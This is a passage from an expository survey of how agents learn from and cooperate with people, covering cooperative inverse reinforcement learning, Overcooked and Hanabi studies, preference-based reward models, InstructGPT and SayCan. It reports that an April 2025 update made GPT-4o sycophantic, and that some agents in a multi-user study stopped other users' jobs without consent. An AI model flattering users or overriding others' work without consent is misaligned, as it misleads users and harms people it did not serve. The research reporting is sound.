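They trained a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, from scratch. One task was to travel along a corridor past obstacles and people, using only images from a colour and depth camera. The other was to follow a person from about four metres away. Each robot made five decisions a second and trained for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole process took less than 15 minutes. For comparison, they trained cloned policies on the same amount of human driving. The table shows success rates over 20 trials each.

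| Test | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following, four-legged robot: sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

In the sharp-turn test, the person walked off at a right angle as soon as the trial began, which nobody had done during training. The robot running the cloned policy lost sight of the person and turned the wrong way. That policy was trained on recordings of a skilled driver who had kept the person in view, so the recordings contained almost no examples of how to find someone again. The robot that learned from takeovers had lost people during training, and each time its supervisor had shown it how to recover.

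## 2016 to 2026: people acting beside agents in the same environment

When Peng and colleagues' four-legged robot followed a person, its next camera image depended on the person's steps as well as its own, so in that task the person was a second agent in the same environment.

An agent that knows the person's policy $\pi_H$ can average over what the person might do:

$$T_H(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, a_H)$$

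This turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, with the person as part of the environment. The best policy in that MDP is called the best response to $\pi_H$, and it remains best only while the person keeps following $\pi_H$. For the warehouse cart, turning right was the best response to a worker who entered the right aisle less than about 53% of the time.

In a two-player cooperative game, both players receive the same reward. If $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the return they can expect together, there are two main ways to train an agent for such a game:

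$$\text{self-play: } \max_{\pi_1, \pi_2} J(\pi_1, \pi_2) \qquad\qquad \text{best response: } \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_H)$$

In self-play, one program controls both players and improves them together. It needs no people, and it has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. If it converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, but a cooperative game can have several equally good ones. Self-play reaches one of them more or less by chance, and people may have settled on another.

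Training a best response avoids this problem but requires a model of the person. The agent may also lack information about the person's goal.

### A reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models that second difficulty as a game. The game starts by randomly drawing a number or list of numbers, $\theta$, that determines the reward function. Only the person sees $\theta$, though both the person and the robot know how likely each value was. At every step, both choose an action and receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the person's actions are its only evidence about $\theta$. The off-switch game has the same basic structure, but the robot makes only one decision.

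Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, but it assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible while the robot watches. Someone who makes coffee efficiently will not show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate. In the cooperative game, the person benefits from whatever the robot learns, so they may do better by performing the task less efficiently to teach the robot.

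Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If the robot expects an efficient person and sees two staples, it infers that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one item of each kind instead, it infers that the person values them equally.

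| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. For any $\theta$, making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, making two paperclips leads to $92\theta$, and making one of each leads to 51. So the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

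Designers should therefore expect experienced users to give demonstrations that are not the best way to do the task. In a simulated navigation problem with 500 random reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations chosen to be instructive than from efficient ones. The efficient demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map, while the instructive one visited both rewarding areas. Robots also did best when they assumed the demonstrator was somewhat imperfect, because a robot that assumes perfection cannot distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same perfect route.

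The game is difficult to solve. For cooperative games in which each player has private information, the known general methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. This game is easier because $\theta$ is the only private information, so the robot only needs to track the current state and its belief about $\theta$. But a planner must still specify what the person would do for every possible $\theta$. With three actions for the person and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ plans to consider at each step.

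*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor. Since the person knows everything, a program can work out the person's action separately for each $\theta$, which in this example means comparing 30 options instead of 59,049. The method also works with a model of an imperfect person. In the larger games it could solve, the person again acted to teach, and the robot earned more by interpreting those actions as teaching.

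The optimal pair of policies also assumes that the two players agreed on it beforehand, an obstacle that faster computation does not remove. Engineers can program the robot's policy but not the person's.

### The Overcooked study

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, measured what happens when the person has made no such agreement. *SHARPIE* uses the study as its example of people acting as agents.

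Carroll and colleagues began from a difference between competition and cooperation. A competitive agent trained in self-play plans for a perfect opponent, so a human mistake can only help it. In their example, the agent plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. A cooperative agent that plans for a perfect partner chooses the branch with a possible reward of 8, but gets 1, the worst possible result, if the person makes a mistake.

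Their test was a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of them. There were five kitchens:

| Kitchen | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other |
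| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks block each other unless they go round the same way |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round it |

For each kitchen they kept between 12 and 17 recorded games between pairs of people. They split the recordings in half and used behavioural cloning to make a human model from each half. One model served as a training partner. The other stood in for a person in the simulated tests. They then compared four kinds of agent:

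- agents trained in self-play
- agents trained in a population of three, whose members played with one another while altered copies of the best replaced the worst
- agents trained by reinforcement learning with the human model as their partner
- the human model itself, which imitates people and does nothing more

In most kitchens, the agents in the third group had to start with self-play and switch gradually to the human model. Otherwise they tended to leave the cooking to the model and never learned to play well.

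The self-play and population agents scored very highly when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the simulated person, they scored much lower and struggled to match the agent that only imitated people. The agents trained with a human model did much better and came closer to a "gold standard" agent, which had trained with the same model used in the test.

Carroll and colleagues also tested planning programs in two kitchens, with similar results. A planner built for a perfect partner did well when paired with itself but badly with the simulated person. A planner that used a slightly wrong model of the person could do even worse, because the pair got stuck repeating the same moves.

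In the test with real people, 60 participants recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than both the self-play and population agents in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of those two in the others. In some kitchens, these agents and their human partners also outscored pairs of people.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues had discarded 41 games, many because the participant ignored the task and watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. The advantage over self-play was statistically significant without those games ($p = 0.01$) but just missed the usual threshold when they were included ($p = 0.06$). The advantage over population training was significant either way.

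The recordings suggest why the self-play agents did badly with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, they had learned to use only the top pot, so they waited there for their partner to collect the soup while the person was filling the bottom pot. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if traffic would move in one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. An agent trained with the human model kept to the short route when carrying a plate but tended to go whichever way the person went when carrying onions.

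### Passing in a corridor

The same thing can happen with a single choice. Two walkers who meet in a narrow corridor pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Suppose an agent trained in self-play happens to learn to keep left. It always passes its copies safely, but with people who keep right 70% of the time, it will fail to pass safely in 70% of encounters.

| Agent | Success with a copy of itself | Success with people |
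|---|---|---|
| Self-play: always left | 100% | 30% |
| Imitation: right 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| Best response: always right | 100% | 70% |

The rules "always left" and "always right" score the same in self-play, so we can't tell from self-play which one works better with people. The imitator succeeds when both go right ($0.7 \times 0.7$) or both go left ($0.3 \times 0.3$), which is also how often two people would pass each other safely. The best response does better than the people it learned from, as the human-model agents did in some kitchens.

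People also adapt, which helps explain why the gap narrowed with real participants. If everyone remembers which side the agent uses after the first meeting and keeps to it, the self-play agent would succeed an average of 9.3 times over ten meetings and the best response 9.7 times. The human models could not learn like this, so the simulated tests exaggerated how much a strange but consistent habit hurt performance.

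Carroll and colleagues considered whether training with a cloned policy had helped because it added variety, not because the policy resembled people. A cloned policy behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so it exposes an agent to more situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, since population training should also have added variety and did not help. But the members of a population that train together tend to settle on the same habits, so the experiment left open whether agents could learn to work with people by training only with varied artificial partners.

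### Conventions that a stranger could guess

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to stop agents from forming arbitrary habits. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practicing together first.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates the problem of coordinating with a stranger using a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and are paid only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine levers that pay 1. But a stranger cannot know which one, so the chance of a match is 1 in 9 and the expected payment is about 0.11. Two strangers who both reason this way will pull the tenth lever and get 0.9.

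Other-Play builds this reasoning into training. The designer lists the symmetries of the game, which are the ways of relabelling its states and actions that change nothing important. Before each training game, the program picks a relabelling $\phi$ at random and applies it to one player. The agents then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[ J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)) \right]$$

A habit such as "pull lever three" stops working, because one player's lever three may be the other's lever seven. Players earn a reward only through habits that don't depend on how the levers are labelled.

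Other-Play would not help in the corridor. Left and right are interchangeable there, so every policy succeeds half the time after relabelling. People who favour the right have a reason from outside the game, such as the side of the road they drive on, and Other-Play is designed to ignore such reasons.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of a limited number of hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three misplayed cards end the game. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the method used colour swaps as its relabellings.

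The table gives the average scores of agents when they played with their training partner and when they played with agents from separate training runs of the same method. In the "card prediction" versions, the agents also learned to predict whether each of their cards was playable.

| Training | With training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
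| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with the training partner are nearly the same in all four rows, so the problem would not have shown up in them. One self-play agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45% and 85% of games respectively. When different people played the same deck with the two agents, Other-Play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three. For comparison, pairs of people on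 an online Hanabi site average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), though those players may have been more practised.

### Partners of every skill

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, and it assumes that the partner has reasoned in the same way. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, needed neither. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

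1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each with copies of itself. Save each one at the start of training, when it acts almost at random, at the point where it earns half its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent as a best response to all of them, with a partner drawn at random for each game.

Partners from separate runs have different habits. In the corridor, some would keep left and others right, so the new agent would have to watch which way its partner was going. The saved versions differ in skill. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

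When the new agent trained only with the finished versions, and not with the less skilled partners, its deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated person and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner who acted at random. More training runs helped up to about 32 and made little difference after that.

Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each in five kitchens like Carroll's, with partners that changed from game to game. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, with a population or with a human model. Participants also preferred it to each of the other agents, although the preference over the human-model agent was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.047$). The agent moved more than the others, which suggests fewer collisions, and used both cooking pots about as evenly as people did. One participant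 wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around people, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

This makes the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely much more plausible. Variety among partners can substitute for human data, at least if the partners include beginners. This does not show that human data is useless. Strouse and colleagues built their human models from five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had, so the human-model agent may have been weaker than it could have been with more data.

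All 96 partners were also trained for the same reward, and people sometimes want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which a person dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent still adds onions to the pot, which makes the soup worthless. The paper proposes training with partners that have a range of preferences, including ones that score badly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead looked for partners with deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to exceed the average score with an expert human partner.

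### High scores with an unpopular partner

In the Overcooked test, people liked the highest-scoring agent best, but this isn't always so. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with a learned agent, Other-Play, and three with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules based on common human conventions. Participants didn't know which agent was which. The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher and be more popular.

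The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, said they understood it better and thought it was the better player. The 19 more experienced players rated the learned agent especially low, while the ten novices rated the two about the same. The three participants who scored 24 out of 25 with the learned agent all gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot.

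People commented that the learned agent would ignore a hint or discard the card the hint referred to. Experienced players rely on a partner who interprets hints as they do. Some participants found the learned agent easy to play with, but only because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

The study tested only two agents, so it could not show whether people disliked learned partners in general or just this one. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 241 people and eight agents, one of which chose its moves at random. Some learned agents received higher ratings than the rule-based ones. These agents were trained with off-belief learning, which at its simplest level teaches an agent to act on what the rules and cards reveal rather than on private conventions.

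Excluding the random agent, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with a pool of unrelated programs did not predict its ratings. Obvious blunders mattered more. Across agents, each additional percentage point in the rate at which an agent discarded a card it had enough information to identify as playable went with a rating 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. The exact figure is uncertain because such discards were rare and the ratings covered only seven agents without the random one. Still, the pattern suggests that an agent may need to avoid moves that look foolish to its partner, even if they are good.

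Researchers are still working out how to measure how well people and agents cooperate. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used data from 409 people in three studies to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent that had trained alongside the rule-based one.

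### More kitchens and more goals

Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for each kitchen. They suggested that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, and that self-play might then be enough. Kunal Jha and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a program that can generate billions of kitchens. Their agent trained with only one partner but in a constantly changing environment. It did better with real people than agents trained by competing methods, so variety in the environment can partly replace variety among partners. A habit such as "always use the top pot" is useless if the next kitchen has no top pot, but getting out of the way works almost everywhere.

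All these agents know what counts as success. Also in 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger version of the game in which only the person knows the reward. A person builds a structure in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without being told what the structure is. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many for a program to keep a separate probability for each. Their method, AssistanceZero, is based on AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network in AssistanceZero also predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and the search uses those predictions to plan while the goal is still uncertain. The assistant outperformed assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. In a test with people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they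 needed to finish a building.

### Groups with several people and several agents

When there are more than two players, the number of agents of the same kind matters. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied groups of 20 travellers who chose between two roads. Each road became slower as more travellers used it, so success depended on travellers making different choices. Some groups received a tip about the less crowded road together with a warning, which gave everyone the same forecast of what the others would do.

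Groups made up entirely of AI agents reacted to the warning by avoiding the emptier road. Their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Twelve groups of people, 240 in all, stayed close to an even split between the roads. In 24 mixed groups with another 240 people, the imbalance grew with the share of agents, and people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. The people had in effect found a best response to the agents. If each agent had been travelling for someone, that person would have had the longer journey.

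*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used simulated settings and users to study that arrangement, in which everyone sends their own agent. It compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served all the users at once. In one setting, researchers share an overnight budget for running AI models that is too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers want their changes merged before a release deadline. In a third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows how close two of Anthropic's models came to the best possible result when the agents in a team could message one another. For the clinic, it gives the share of urgent patients who were seen in time without leaving a displaced patient stranded.

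| Setting | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Release deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, a shared food order or booking, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

A lack of information was only part of the problem. In clinic cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls, for 80% of the patients the Opus 5 team failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts. In the shared-budget setting, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. No agent had the job of deciding whose work mattered most.

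Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the shared-budget teams and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then outperformed the single agent, but teams of 16 did not. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95.3% without a lead, well above the single agent's, after the team was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call.

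Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Given the Hanabi players' ratings, higher scores may not mean that real users would be pleased, especially those whose jobs were stopped.

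## 2017 to 2026: comparisons and plain language

Paliskara and colleagues improved their clinic agents by telling them, in English, to book urgent patients the same day. This worked because developers train language models to follow instructions. The method behind much of that training was first used on video games and simulated robots, where it meant that nobody had to sit watching the agent and pressing a reward button.

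### Comparing two clips

With TAMER and similar methods, the trainer has to be present while the agent learns. That is bearable for 15 minutes of Tetris, but an agent with a deep neural network may need thousands of hours of play. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. They used the judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which supplied the reward for everything the agent did. Three processes ran at the same time:

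1. The agent acted, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to collect more of the reward that the model predicted.
2. The program took pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person chose the better clip, called them equally good, or said they could not compare them.
3. The program retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, leaving out the pairs that people could not compare.

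The reward model gives a number $\hat{r}$ for each step. To turn these numbers into a prediction of what a person will choose, Christiano and colleagues added them up over each clip and used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat{r}_1}}{e^{\sum \hat{r}_1} + e^{\sum \hat{r}_2}}$$

If the rewards in the first clip add up to 2 and those in the second to 1, the formula gives $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or 73%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger player wins.

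Training adjusts the model to give the person's actual choices the highest probability it can. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second, so a surprising answer changes the model more. People make careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The predictions therefore included a 10% chance that an answer was random, which lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%.

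The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Sums of 12 and 11 also give 73%, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. This can matter in a task that ends. In the three-state world, finishing at once was worth 3.6 and going round for ever was worth 0. Adding 1 to the reward for every step would change these values to 5.5 and 10, making it better never to finish, yet comparisons between clips of equal length would stay the same. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks because an ending can give away the goal, and removing them prevents this problem too.

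| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Mixed: better than the true reward in one racing game, stuck on the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars | About 1,300 | Learned, but confused by changes of background |

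Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so a task in the first two rows needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The last three tasks had no reward function, and the researchers judged those clips themselves, which took under an hour for the backflip. In the racing game, people preferred any progress towards overtaking. Their preferences shaped the reward without anyone having to work out a potential function, and gave the agent something to learn from long before it could pass a car.

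Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because people found it hard to score them consistently. On the robot tasks, a reward model learned much better from simulated comparisons than from the true total reward of each clip, but on Atari neither kind of training data was consistently better.

### InstructGPT

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learns to predict the next piece of text on a web page, but the most likely continuation of a request is not always a helpful answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) created InstructGPT by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, with the help of about 40 contractors.

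1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. A reward model learned from these with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving one number to each whole answer.
3. The language model then practised on 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked answers, and the reward model scored its attempts.

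The prompt serves as the state and the answer as the action, and the episode ends after one answer. The reward has two parts:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{imitation}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $\pi_{\text{imitation}}$ the model from the first step. The second part penalises answers that have become much more probable than they were after imitation. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer is now 100 times as probable, its score falls by $0.1 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.46$. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

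Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising a given text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. It still answered questions with false premises as if the premises were true, and gave long, hedged answers to simple questions.

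The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had learned from, and 70% of those made by other contractors. The models were therefore wrong about as often as the contractors disagreed with one another. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors also had to guess what someone else had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe InstructGPT as fitting the stated preferences of a particular group rather than "human values" in general.

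Later methods, such as direct preference optimisation (2023), do without a separate reward model. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a simple version of the idea, which calculates the probability of a preference from the policy itself:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\pi(\tau_1)^{\alpha}}{\pi(\tau_1)^{\alpha} + \pi(\tau_2)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy takes all the actions in the sequence $\tau$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the predicted preferences depend on that probability. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ in place of each step's reward, so fitting it to people's choices trains the policy directly. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy is twice as likely to produce the first sequence as the second, the formula predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability two thirds.

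### What changes when nobody holds the button

A supervisor who presses a button as the warehouse cart turns left is judging one moment, and the program has to estimate which action the press was about. A rater who compares recordings of two trips can take as long as they like, so reaction time does not matter, but the rater does not indicate which turn made one trip better. The reward model has to infer that from many pairs by finding what the preferred trips have in common.

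Comparisons also avoid two habits of live trainers. Cobot's users stopped giving feedback once they were satisfied, whereas a rater comparing clips has to answer each question. The people who rated the virtual dog judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. In a comparison, the rater judges each clip against the other, so a choice between two clumsy early attempts is still informative after the agent has improved.

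The drawback is that the agent learns from a model of the person's judgement. A live trainer who sees the cart do something absurd can stop praising it, but a reward model that mistakenly scores that behaviour highly will keep rewarding it. Because the agent is trained to maximise reward, it is likely to find such mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons collected at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Its reward model had not been trained on judgements of such play. Fresh comparisons during training correct these errors, and InstructGPT's penalty limits how far the policy can move from behaviour that people have judged.

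Neither safeguard helps if people really do prefer the wrong thing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its account of the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

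OpenAI trained its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

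A small change in weights can have this effect, even if both signals are useful and neither changes. Suppose the primary signal gives 1.0 to a candid answer and 0.6 to a flattering one, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer earns $1 - 0.8w$ and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.3w$. The candid answer earns more until $w$ reaches about 0.36, after which training favours the flattering one.

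Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. But that trial partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used, so it was a poor way to find problems with those ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

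The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI sent the model a message by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. On Monday OpenAI began to replace the policy by restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The account supports only a limited conclusion about user ratings, because OpenAI gives no weights or measurements, describes its assessment as early, and says that other changes, including those to memory and data freshness, may also have contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. TAMER could ignore future rewards because its trainers had already considered the long-term effects of the agent's actions, but someone who rates a chatbot's advice usually has not yet acted on it and may simply have enjoyed reading it.

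OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

### SayCan: what is useful and what is possible

Language models also gave robots a way to receive messages. Kuhlmann's parser had handled only restricted English, whereas a large language model already contains a good deal of information about how people clean up a spill, but not about what a particular robot can do. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it might suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none.

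Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, solved this by giving the model a fixed list of skills to choose from. Their system, SayCan, is the example of messages in *SHARPIE*, which cites the 2023 publication. It scores every skill on the list by multiplying two probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p(\text{skill is a useful next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{skill will succeed} \mid \text{state})$$

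The first score comes from the language model, which rates how well a short description such as "pick up the sponge" continues the plan. The second is the skill's value function, learned through reinforcement learning. If a skill earns a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, with no discounting, this value is the probability of success. People supplied these rewards too. Three raters watched a video of each attempt, which counted as a success if two of them agreed that it had succeeded.

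Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view.

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

SayCan first looks for a sponge, whereas the language model alone would choose to pick up one that the robot cannot see. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and scores every skill again, repeating this process with each chosen skill until "done" gets the highest score.

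Ahn and colleagues tested the system on a wheeled robot with one arm, using 101 instructions that ranged from "let go of the coke can" to requests that took more than ten steps. They ran the tests in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. The language model was Google's PaLM.

| Version | Correct plan | Task carried out |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
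| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Without the chance of success | 67% | not tested |
| With FLAN, an older and smaller language model | 70% | 61% |
| Instruction given straight to the skill policy | no plan | 0% |

The last three rows are from the mock kitchen. Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected planning, but the arm failed more often. On the longest tasks the robot succeeded 47% of the time in either kitchen. It usually failed because the language model stopped too soon, for example after fetching one of two objects. About two thirds of all errors came from the language model and the rest from wrong estimates of success. The model also handled "a snack that isn't an apple" poorly until the researchers had it write a short explanation of the request before choosing a skill.

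SayCan could detect that a skill had just failed only through the success estimates for the next step. Inner Monologue, a follow-up from the same year, added reports on whether each skill had worked, descriptions of the scene and comments from people. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) and Gemini Robotics (2025) replaced the list of skills with a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Some newer robots still use a separate model to plan.

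### Robots that ask for help

SayCan chooses the skill with the highest score, even when another scores almost as high. If a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter and someone says "place the bowl in the microwave", a robot should ask which one. A language model's confidence is a poor guide to when the robot should ask, because these models are often confident and wrong.

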